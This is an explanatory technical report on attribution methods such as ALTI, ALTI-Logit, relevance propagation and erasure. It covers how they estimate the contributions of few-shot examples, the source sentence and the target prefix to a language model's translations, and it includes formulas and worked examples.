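# Measuring how much few-shot examples and the source sentence contribute to a language model's translation

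## Few-shot translation prompts and what it means for a part to contribute

A large language model can translate between languages even if nobody trained it specifically for translation. In few-shot translation, the user writes a prompt containing a few examples, which are sentences paired with their translations, followed by a new sentence. The model then continues the text with a translation of the new sentence. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. These estimates can be reported as a contribution ratio, which is one part's score divided by another's. A sentence with a ratio of 0.5 to the first example contributed half as much as that example.

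Contribution scores might help catch bad translations, since a translation should depend on its source sentence. But different methods measure different things, and most of the direct evidence on few-shot prompts comes from one study of 7-billion-parameter models, *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024).

### The prompt and its parts

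Here is an invented prompt with two examples, in the template that Zaranis and colleagues used. Each line starts with the name of a language.

| Text | Part |
|---|---|
| German: Der Zug hat Verspätung. | example source, first example |
| English: The train is late. | example target, first example |
| German: Der Fahrstuhl ist kaputt. | example source, second example |
| English: The lift is broken. | example target, second example |
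| German: Wo ist der Fahrstuhl? | source sentence |
| English: Where is the | target prefix (after the label) |

A part is a stretch of input that the analysis treats as one unit. Each example has two parts, its source side and its target side, labeled E1|SRC and E1|TGT for the first example. The source sentence, which the model has to translate, is another part. The target prefix is also a part, and consists of the words of the translation generated so far, here "Where is the". It starts out empty. With five examples, the usual number in the 2024 study, there are twelve parts.

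Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, distinguish two ways examples can help. They can show the task (translate from German into English, in this format), and they can give useful information about the particular sentence. In the invented prompt, both examples show the task, but only the second could help with the word "Fahrstuhl".

### How the model produces the translation

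The models are decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The outline below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention first brings in information from other positions: each of several attention heads computes a weight for every position open to it, and sums the vectors at those positions, after a learned transformation, in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The model adds the result of each step to the vector already there instead of replacing it, and this addition is the residual connection. Leaving out normalisation,

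$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_{i,j}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives at position $i$ to position $j$, and $W_{OV}^{l,h}$ is that head's learned transformation.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Information can therefore pass from every example into the source sentence, but not the other way round. After a few layers, the vector at "Fahrstuhl" in the source sentence may hold a good deal of information about lifts from the second example, and later attention to that position carries this information along. Attention weights in a single layer are thus a poor guide to which input tokens the information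 came from, and a method for identifying those tokens has to trace the mixing back through all the layers.

At the last position of the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With greedy decoding the model takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs again:

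$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y}\, P(y \mid \text{prompt}, \hat{y}_{<t}).$$

A model makes twenty such predictions to produce a translation of twenty tokens. Each prediction has its own set of contributions, and the target prefix grows from zero tokens at the first prediction to nineteen at the last.

The prefix, meaning the words already generated, is an awkward part because it is both the model's output and its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much counting the prefix changes an analysis, though for question answering rather than translation. On average, the prefix received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. Holding the prefix fixed and attributing only to the prompt changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens. Zaranis and colleagues count the prefix.

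### Information mixing and effect on the output

A part's "contribution" can mean two things. One is how much of the information in the vector behind the output came from that part, which this report calls information mixing. The other is how the output would differ if that part were changed or missing, which this report calls effect. ALTI, the method used in the 2024 study, estimates information mixing, while erasure measures effect by removing a part and running the model again.

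Measuring contribution by mixing and by effect can give different answers without either being wrong. Suppose a tracing method finds, for the invented prompt, that 30% of the information behind the translation comes from the first example, 25% from the source sentence and only 10% from the second example. If the first example is deleted, the model still writes "Where is the lift?", because the second example also shows that the task is to translate German into English. The first example therefore contributed nothing by effect, although it contributed more than the source sentence by mixing. If only the second example is deleted, the output changes despite that example's 10% share. The model writes "Where is the elevator?" because nothing else in the prompt shows that the user prefers British English.

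Something close to this happens in real models. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards and varied that layer. In LLAMA 7B, which has 32 layers, blocking from an early layer left translation quality close to zero. Quality rose steeply as the start of the block moved up through the middle layers, in some models with jumps of over 20 points on BLEU, a score of word overlap with a human translation. Blocking from about layer 14 for French to English, and about layer 18 for English to French, reduced quality little or not at all. But when Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the whole prompt, including the source sentence, LLAMA never got back to its normal quality, however late the block began.

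By the middle layers, the model had already extracted the necessary information from the examples, which Sia and colleagues interpret as task recognition. The output hardly depended on attention to the examples after that point, but a method that sums information flow over all layers will count that attention too.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found a similar gap in newer models. Their task has no few-shot examples. Instead, the model uses preceding sentences to resolve an ambiguous word, such as a pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier noun. They distinguish between a head that attends to the helpful word, a head whose attention to it is necessary (accuracy falls when they force that attention down to 1%) and a head whose attention to it is beneficial (accuracy rises when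 they force it up to 99%). Across four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, a head's average attention to a word did not necessarily correspond to any effect on performance. Maka and colleagues suspect redundancy, with several heads able to perform the same function. Their result concerns single heads, and a whole example might behave differently, but redundancy also makes the first example in the invented prompt dispensable.

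### Where the question came from

Researchers first asked about relative contributions in older translation systems, which had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder generates the translation from those vectors and the target prefix. These systems sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the source, and a common explanation was that the prefix influenced the output too strongly. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) were the first to measure the contributions of the source and the prefix directly, in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They did this by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation to the transformer.

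Relevance propagation runs backwards. It starts with the logit of the predicted token and distributes that amount over the network one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ in layer $l+1$ has relevance $R_j^{(l+1)}$, each neuron $i$ in the layer below receives a portion of it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = v_{ij}\, R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad \sum_i v_{ij} = 1.$$

Because the portions always add up to the whole, the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation principle. In an encoder-decoder system some of the relevance leaves the decoder for the encoder on the way down, but the sum over all source and prefix tokens still equals the logit. Dividing by that logit gives, at every generation step $t$,

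$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1.$$

If the logit is 12 and the source tokens receive 9 of it, the source has a share of 0.75 and the prefix has 0.25. Voita and colleagues saw the method's main advantage as giving each token's proportion of the influence, whereas other methods gave an importance score with no fixed total.

They used it to test the suspicion about hallucination. In English-French systems, the source share fell as the translation grew longer. It dropped sharply when they fed the decoder a random prefix from another sentence, even a one-token prefix. Systems with more training data generally had higher source shares.

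Relevance propagation divides a fixed total, the prediction the model made, without running the model on any other input, so the resulting shares do not measure effects. A source share of 0.75, for example, does not imply that the prediction would lose three quarters of its score if the source were removed. The division also depends on the rule that sets $v_{ij}$. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because they judged from visual inspection that including the negative ones gave no reasonable patterns.

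When the only parts are the source sentence and the translation prefix, one number describes both contributions, because a decrease in one is an equal increase in the other. If a few-shot prompt brings the number of parts to twelve, a low source share may mean that the model relied on its own prefix, on an example that happens to contain the right phrase, or on the wrong example. Zaranis and colleagues point out that low source contribution may therefore be a weaker warning sign in language models than in encoder-decoder systems. Language models also have no separate encoder. They process the examples, source sentence and translation as one sequence, so the representation of the source sentence already contains information from the examples before the model generates the first word of the translation.

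### The 2024 study

Earlier work on context in language-model translation mostly measured effect, by altering the prompt and seeing how much translation quality dropped. Zaranis and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP 2024) studied how the model mixes information from different parts of the prompt. They compared four models with a common origin, so that differences between them point to differences in training.

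| Model | Training | COMET-22, German to English | COMET-22, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 7B | general-purpose base model | 82.25 | 78.79 |
| TOWER-MONO | LLAMA-2 plus 20 billion tokens of monolingual text | 82.45 | 80.99 |
| TOWER | LLAMA-2 plus 20 billion tokens, one-third of them parallel text | 83.22 | 84.40 |
| TOWERINSTRUCT | TOWER plus fine-tuning on translation-related instructions | 85.72 | 88.11 |

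COMET-22 is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher is better. Parallel text means sentences paired with their translations. The most informative comparison is between TOWER and TOWER-MONO, because they share the same training procedure and amount of text and differ only in the parallel data. TOWERINSTRUCT is harder to interpret because its fine-tuning changed both its skill at translation and its exposure to few-shot prompts. *Tower* (Alves, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) reports that three quarters of the fine-tuning records were instructions without any examples and the rest had one, three or five.

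The sentences came from the test sets of WMT22, the 2022 round of an annual machine translation competition, in four directions: 1,021 from German to English, 1,174 from English to German, 1,017 from Russian to English and 1,107 from English to Russian. German was the second most frequent language in LLAMA-2's training data, after English, and Russian made up about 0.13%.

Each prompt contained five examples from an existing collection, whose compilers had picked them for quality and for similarity to the source sentence. Zaranis and colleagues shuffled the examples so that the most similar one would not always be in the same position, and repeated the main analysis with a second shuffle. All translations used greedy decoding.

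The attribution method needs so much memory that the study excluded every case in which the prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens. It also excluded translations of ten tokens or fewer. The 400 tokens have to hold ten example sentences, a source sentence and a translation, which leaves about 33 tokens for each, including language labels, so the findings are about fairly short sentences.

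These results are also about models that are now old. LLAMA-2 dates from 2023, and Zaranis and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models or for families other than LLAMA. No rerun on newer models appears to have come out by November 2026. In the closest work, *Translation Heads* (2026), Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues looked in three families of open models for the attention heads that produce the target language and those that preserve the meaning, but not for the parts of the prompt that contribute most.

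A rerun of Zaranis and colleagues' study would probably need a new prompt. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 systems, including Tower-Plus-72B, a much larger successor to TOWER. They started with a template from the same 2023 work on prompting that Zaranis and colleagues had used, but dropped it because some models added explanations before and after the translation.

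The way the text is divided into parts may also need revising. In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list useful fragments from up to three examples before it translates, and got better translations than with ordinary few-shot prompting. The text before each new word then includes fragments that the model has copied from the examples, and these belong neither to the examples nor to the target prefix.

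## Contribution as information mixing: the ALTI method

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), the method used in the 2024 study, estimates how much of the vector behind an output word came from each input token. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced it for text classifiers in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. ALTI first works out, within each layer, what fraction of a position's new vector came from each position in the layer below. It then multiplies these fractions through the layers, back to the input tokens.

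### Why attention weights mislead

An attention weight alone doesn't measure how much a token contributes, because the head multiplies the weight by a transformed vector whose length matters as much as the weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Researchers have nevertheless often taken the weights, which add up to 1 for each head at every position, as the relative importance of the tokens.

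This is common in translation. In encoder-decoder systems, much of the decoder's attention often goes to the marker at the end of the source sentence, where the transformed vectors are close to zero in length. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found that attention to this marker rises with the amount of information coming from the target prefix. They concluded that the model skips the source by attending to the marker. Someone who relied on the attention weights alone would wrongly conclude that the marker was the most important part of the source.

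They also tested both kinds of score on 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. Word alignments based on attention weights had an error rate of 47.7%, compared with 38.8% for those based on ALTI's contributions within a single layer.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which attention weights did even worse. The test used sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". The researchers hid the verb from BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and checked which words the scores picked out. Raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random numbers did.

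Even a perfect set of weights would leave out the residual connection, which often supplies much of a position's new vector.

### Contributions within one layer

ALTI analyses the attention block, which consists of the attention heads, the residual connection and a normalisation step. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a vector within a steady range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scaling and shift. If $\sigma$ counts as a fixed number, everything except the shift is a linear operation $L$, and applying a linear operation to a sum is the same as applying it to each term and adding up the results. The block's output at position $i$ is therefore a sum with one vector for each position $j$:

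$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \varepsilon_i,$$

$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_h a_{i,j}^{h}\, x_j W_{OV}^{h}\Big) L \;\; (j \neq i), \qquad T_i(x_i) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(x_i + \sum_h a_{i,i}^{h}\, x_i W_{OV}^{h}\Big) L.$$

The transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$ is what position $j$ adds to the output at position $i$, summed over all heads. $T_i(x_i)$ also includes the residual connection. The term $\varepsilon_i$ contains learned constants that are not attributed to any position. This form applies to BERT, which normalises after adding the residual. Newer models such as LLAMA-2 normalise each vector before attention, so each $x_j$ has its own $\sigma$, but the output is still a sum with one vector per position.

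The sum is exact for the input the model processed, but it does not predict what would happen with a different input, because the attention weights and $\sigma$ would change too. This is one reason ALTI measures mixing rather than effect.

The next step is to turn each vector into a number. Kobayashi and colleagues, who worked out the sum in 2021, used the vector's length. Ferrando and colleagues had two objections. Length ignores direction, so a vector that points away from the output can still score highly. And a few dimensions in transformer vectors hold extremely large values, which dominate the ordinary (Euclidean) length because it squares every value. ALTI instead measures how close each vector is to the output. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in all dimensions without squaring them:

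$$d_{i,j} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k})}.$$

The numerator is the score of position $j$, and dividing by the sum of all scores makes the contributions at each position add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with only two dimensions and no constants. The output is (8, 2), so its Manhattan length is 10.

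| Position | Vector it adds | Distance from the output | Score | Contribution | Share by Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.5, −0.5) | 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | (2.5, 3.5) | 7 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

A position that added nothing would have the vector (0, 0), at a distance of 10 from the output, and would score exactly 0. Position 3 is even further away because it pulls the output in the opposite direction. The cutoff therefore sets its score to 0, although its share by length would be 12%.

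Less intuitively, a position can also lose credit by adding too much, if other positions then cancel the excess. For example, a vector of (16, 4) points in exactly the same direction as the output, but it would score 0 because it is also at a distance of 10 from the output.

In the tests by Ferrando and colleagues, most of the improvement came from using distance instead of length, and a smaller part came from using Manhattan instead of Euclidean distance.

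### Tracing contributions back to the input

The contributions in layer $l$ form a matrix $C^l$. Row $i$ gives the fraction of position $i$'s new vector that came from each position in the layer below. From the second layer on, however, the vectors below are already mixtures.

ALTI handles this with rollout, a procedure that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for attention weights. It treats the network as a graph in which information flows along paths from input tokens to final vectors. The amount flowing along one path is the product of the fractions on its steps, and the total from one token is the sum over all its paths. Multiplying the matrices does the whole calculation:

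$$M^L = C^L \cdot C^{L-1} \cdots C^1.$$

The original attention rollout averaged the attention matrix with the identity matrix in every layer, which assumes that half of each vector comes through attention and half through the residual connection. ALTI instead uses the contributions it calculates.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens. In the second layer, the third position draws 0.1 of its vector from position 1, 0.3 from position 2 and 0.6 from itself. The first layer's matrix is

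$$C^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask. To trace the third position back to the input tokens, rollout weights the rows of this matrix by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

$$0.1\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.3\,(0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6\,(0.2, 0.3, 0.5) = (0.34,\; 0.36,\; 0.30).$$

The third token has the largest contribution in the second layer alone, at 0.6, but the smallest of the three after tracing. The first token's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.34. With a causal mask, tracing can only shift contributions towards earlier tokens.

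Rollout assumes that a vector is a uniform blend. If 40% of the vector at position 2 came from token 1, rollout attributes 40% of anything a later layer takes from position 2 to token 1. Heads can be more selective, because their learned transformations can extract some of the information in a vector and ignore the rest. Suppose that in the German-English prompt from the previous section, 20% of the vector at "Fahrstuhl" in the source sentence came from the example about the broken lift. A head might extract only the information that this user writes "lift", all of which came from the example. Rollout would still attribute only 20% of what the head took to the example.

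### From classifiers to few-shot prompts

Ferrando and colleagues first applied ALTI to BERT and two related models, which do not generate text. To judge whether a review is positive or negative, the classifier uses the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, so that token's row of $M^L$ contains the scores for the input words. When the model predicts a missing verb, the scores are in the row for the gap. Ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights gave more similar explanations under ALTI than under gradient methods, which score a token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in it.

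Encoder-decoder translation models need an extra step because each decoder layer has two attention blocks. The first attends to the target prefix, and the second, cross-attention, attends to the encoded source sentence. The extended version of the method, ALTI+, calculates contributions for both blocks and combines them at the residual connection around cross-attention. Suppose that at one position, 0.7 of a layer's output comes from the encoder and 0.3 comes through this residual connection. If the first block drew equally on two prefix tokens, the layer's contributions are 0.7 for the source and 0.15 for each prefix token.

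The encoder mixes words too, so ALTI+ multiplies the 0.7 by the encoder's contribution matrix to find which source words it came from. It then adds up the source information that enters at each decoder layer. At every generation step, the source and prefix contributions sum to 1, as they do in relevance propagation.

Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to measure how much the encoder mixes information from different source words. In a six-layer German-English model, 41% of the final encoder vector at each position came from the word at that position, compared with more than 47% in a twelve-layer multilingual model. The method also showed dependencies between output words. In one translation from Spanish, "Williams" depended on the preceding "Mr.", and "for" depended on "thanks".

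The method is simpler again for decoder-only models, which have one kind of attention block and one matrix per layer. With $S$ prompt tokens and $T$ generated tokens, each matrix has $S+T$ rows and columns. Zaranis and colleagues multiplied the matrices of all layers and used the last $T$ rows, which contain each context token's contributions to the translation. They chose ALTI because it is simple and others had used it successfully, for instance to detect hallucinations and toxic language in translations.

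ALTI needs a lot of memory for long prompts because it computes a transformed vector for every pair of positions. Vectors in LLAMA-2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so for 400 tokens, one layer's transformed vectors have 400 × 400 × 4,096 entries. That is about 655 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the layer's ordinary output has 1.6 million numbers. The causal mask makes almost half of the pairs unnecessary, but a program that handles the 32 heads separately before summing them needs far more memory. Memory use grows with the square of the prompt's length, so 2,000 tokens would need 25 times as much as 400. With three workstation graphics cards, Zaranis and colleagues had to limit both model size and prompt length.

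### The feed-forward layers and Value Zeroing

ALTI ignores the feed-forward network that follows the attention block in every layer. This network cannot bring in information from other tokens, but it can change how much of the existing information remains. If 40% of a vector came from an example and 60% from the source sentence, the network might produce an output that depends only on the source part, and ALTI would still assign 40% to the example.

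Ferrando and colleagues tested one of the components they had left out, the normalisation step that follows the feed-forward network in BERT. Adding it made almost no difference. This does not show whether adding the network itself, which contains most of a layer's parameters, would also make little difference.

Mohebbi and colleagues criticised ALTI for this omission and proposed Value Zeroing, which includes the whole layer. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, they set the value vector of $j$, the vector from which attention takes its information, to zero in every head. They then calculate the layer's output at $i$ again, feed-forward network included, and measure how far it has moved:

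$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\; \tilde{x}_i\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}$ the output without $j$'s value vector. A score of 0 means that the direction of the output did not change. The attention weights stay as they were. If Mohebbi and colleagues had deleted the token instead, all the weights would have shifted, and the result would have included that shift as well as the missing information.

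Value Zeroing measures a small effect inside one layer, so it falls between measures of mixing and measures of effect. To get from layers to input tokens, it normalises the scores and uses rollout, so it still assumes uniform blending. When Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out words in BERT's input, the results agreed somewhat better with Value Zeroing's scores than with ALTI's. However, they tested Value Zeroing only on encoder models, which do not generate text.

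### The choice of word and ALTI-Logit

ALTI also stops at the final vector, before the model calculates logits from it and chooses a word. After "Where is the", it therefore gives the same contributions for "lift", "elevator" and every other possible next word. The contributions also do not show whether a token made the chosen word more or less likely. If the first example in the prompt had contained "elevator", that word might have lowered the logit of "lift" and still received a large contribution. The cutoff at zero does not help, because it removes vectors that point away from the block's output, whether or not they favour the chosen word.

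In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems with ALTI-Logit. It relies on the residual connections, which make the final vector the sum of the initial one and everything that attention and the feed-forward networks added. To get the logit of word $w$, the model multiplies the final vector by a learned vector $U_w$, and it can equally well multiply each addition separately. Leaving out constants and the last normalisation,

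$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_t^0\, U_w + \sum_l \sum_{j \le t} z_{t,j}^l\, U_w + \sum_l f_t^l\, U_w,$$

where $z_{t,j}^l$ is what attention in layer $l$ added from position $j$, and $f_t^l$ is what the feed-forward network added. Each term is a number of logits, and it can be negative.

The middle terms belong to positions in intermediate layers, where the vectors are already mixed. ALTI-Logit traces them back with the matrices from ALTI. If $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the fraction of position $j$'s vector that came from input token $s$ by the time it enters layer $l$, the contribution of token $s$ to word $w$ is

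$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_{j \le t} m_{j,s}^{l-1}\, \big(z_{t,j}^l\, U_w\big).$$

In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the word "time", which completes "once upon a". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. If the second position had subtracted 4 logits instead, "upon" would have contributed 5 − 1 = 4.

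The contrastive form of ALTI-Logit explains why the model chose one word and not a particular alternative. It subtracts a token's contribution to the alternative $f$ from its contribution to the chosen word:

$$\Delta_{(w-f) \leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w \leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f \leftarrow s}.$$

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the German word "Fahrstuhl" in the source sentence contributes 8 logits to "lift" and 7.5 to "elevator", while "lift" in the second example contributes 2 to "lift" and −1 to "elevator". The source contributes four times as much as the example to "lift" alone, but it contributes only 0.5 to the choice of "lift" over "elevator", compared with 3 from the example. Both results are right, because the source is the main reason the translation mentions a lift at all, and the example is the main reason it uses the British word.

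Ferrando and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "A report about the Impressionists has". Contrasting "has" with "have" correctly identified "report" as the subject of the verb, even though the plural noun "Impressionists" was closer. They advised against treating the scores as a definitive explanation and recommended the method as a debugging tool to use alongside others.

Zaranis and colleagues obtained their findings with plain ALTI, so the contributions they report are never negative. A large contribution from an example means that much of the information in the final vector came from that example, not that the example made the words in the translation more likely.

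### ALTI-Logit on Llama models

The first version of ALTI-Logit worked with GPT-2 and two other model families from before 2023. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) extended it to Llama models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They kept the tracing the same but changed the formula for what each position adds, because newer Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of value vectors, and all Llama models use a simpler normalisation that rescales a vector without first subtracting its mean. On Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the method was worse at finding the subject of a verb than it had been on GPT-2.

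In the examples shown for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the subject but also to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. That token has no content and isn't part of any example. In a few-shot prompt it would come directly before the first example, so the result could depend on whether an analysis counts it with that example or leaves it out.

ALTI-Logit counts what the feed-forward networks add to the logit, but it does not trace these contributions back to the input tokens. It assigns each one to the layer where it was added, even if the network was responding to information from an example. Arras and colleagues point out that relevance propagation continues through these networks to the input tokens. The part of the logit that ALTI-Logit does not assign to any token can be large. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (November 2026) applied an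 adapted version of the method to three models that process sound and video as well as text. The scores of all input positions together accounted for a median of only 12% to 54% of the logit, depending on the model.

Plain ALTI shows no such gap because it divides every row by its total, so its contributions add up to 1 however large the feed-forward networks' effect is.

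## Contribution as the effect of removing or changing an input

Erasure estimates the effect of part of the input by comparing the model's output with and without it. The meaning of the score depends on whether the comparison is between probabilities or finished translations, and on what, if anything, replaces the missing part.

### Scoring a fixed translation

The usual procedure keeps the translation that the model wrote from the full prompt. It then takes one example out and computes how probable the same translation is after the shortened prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a part's score as the fall in log-probability. For the translation $\hat{y}$ and example $k$,

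$$e_k = \log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{prompt without } k),$$

$$\log P(\hat{y} \mid \cdot) = \sum_t \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid \cdot,\, \hat{y}_{<t}).$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the example halves the translation's probability.

In the German-English prompt with the late train and the broken lift, suppose the model gives "lift" a probability of 0.7 after "Where is the", but only 0.07 when the second example is removed. If the other words stay as probable as before, the second example scores ln(0.7/0.07) = 2.3. If removing only the first example raises the probability of "Where" from 0.90 to 0.94 and changes nothing else, the first example scores −0.04, because it made the translation slightly less probable. The model can score all the words in a single pass, since the text already exists.

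The total works well for a whole translation but can mislead for a single word. If the translation continued with "I need the lift", the second "lift" would stay probable without the second example, because the model could still copy the first "lift". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer that gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The birth year comes from a sentence in the prompt, but the age follows from the birth year already in the answer, so removing that sentence may hardly affect the age's probability.

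Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add this indirect influence back. They score how much each generated word depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated word, and multiply the scores along each chain of words, much as rollout does through the layers. They set negative scores to zero to keep the totals stable, so the results don't show which parts made a word less probable.

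### Letting the model translate again

The alternative is to let the model write a new translation from the altered prompt. Experiments that corrupt the examples in prompts for GPT models do this and measure translation quality.

In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) tested a popular prompting strategy in which the model analyses the source text before translating it. GPT-4o-mini translated 960 English texts into each of eight languages, once with the analysis and once without. GPT-4o then listed the main differences between the two translations and counted how many in each it could trace to the analysis. The translation made without the analysis served as a control, because any match between it and the analysis had to be a coincidence.

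GPT-4o traced far more differences to the analysis in the translations that had followed it, so the analysis did influence the wording. The analysis did not generally improve the wording, since its influence appeared in about as many of the translations that got worse as of those that got better.

A fall in log-probability can reveal an effect too small to change any word. A new translation shows only the effects that change the text, but it also shows what the model would have written instead. Producing one takes more work, because the model has to generate every word again and someone has to compare the results. If the model samples its words, two translations can also differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs several translations from each version of the input. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how the steps of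 a model's written reasoning depend on one another. They kept the text fixed, partly to avoid this extra work.

### The choice of baseline input

Every effect is a difference between results on the real prompt and on another prompt, called the baseline input. There are four common choices of baseline for a few-shot example.

| Baseline | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Deletion | the loss from having one example fewer |
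| Neutral filler, such as a row of placeholder words | the loss when the example's place is full but its text is meaningless |
| Plausible replacement, such as "The chair is broken" | the value of this wording over other likely wordings |
| Zero-shot prompt | the gain over a prompt with no examples |

The simplest way to change the input is to delete part of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this, though they note that it can change the meaning of what remains. For example, deleting the middle sentence of "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco" makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Few-shot examples rarely refer to one another, so deleting a whole example leaves a natural prompt. Deleting only its target side puts two German lines in a row, which breaks the prompt's pattern. That break alone may make the translation less probable, whatever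 the deleted sentence said.

Filler keeps the pattern, but such text is rare in the model's training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the resulting distortion, called missingness bias. In one case, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a classifier's diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string UNKWORDS, and measured the bias by comparing how often the model chose each answer with and without the replacements. A simple linear correction of the model's outputs reduced the bias, but they warn that it can overfit when the number of possible outputs is very large, as with a language model's vocabulary. It would therefore be hard to use for translation.

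*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests why ordinary language models lack a good filler for removed inputs. It describes a model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask marker came to mean that no information is present. Models that only predict the next word have no such marker, and they process padding tokens and vectors of zeros as unfamiliar inputs rather than as missing ones. This is also a problem for the baseline in Integrated Gradients, a method that moves each token's vector step by step from a baseline to its real value and adds up the output's response.

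Plausible replacements avoid most of the strangeness. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) replace a random 30% of the tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, a model that fills in gaps, and measure how much the probability of the original next word falls. They raise the importance scores of the replaced tokens in line with the fall, lower the others, and repeat with a new random selection. They stop once they can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the model still ranks the original next word among its top three predictions.

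Replacement measures something narrower than deletion. If "lift" in the second example becomes "chair", the prompt still contains two German-English pairs, so the score leaves out what the example contributes by showing the task. The new pair is also mistranslated, since "Fahrstuhl" does not mean chair, and part of the measured effect may come from this error rather than from the loss of "lift".

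In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) average the response's probability over every token that could stand in a position, instead of choosing a single replacement. They weight each token by how probable the model considers it there. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the real token to this average. This removes only the information about which token stood there and keeps the prompt the same length. The method suits single tokens better than whole examples because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With LLAMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000, even two neighbouring tokens have about a billion.

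A zero-shot prompt removes all the examples at once. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a zero-shot prompt as the baseline for a few-shot prompt in Captum, a software library for attribution. With this baseline, unlike with deletion, an example can score highly just for showing the task. In general, they advise picking a baseline that could occur naturally, for example by replacing one city with another, and changing closely related words together.

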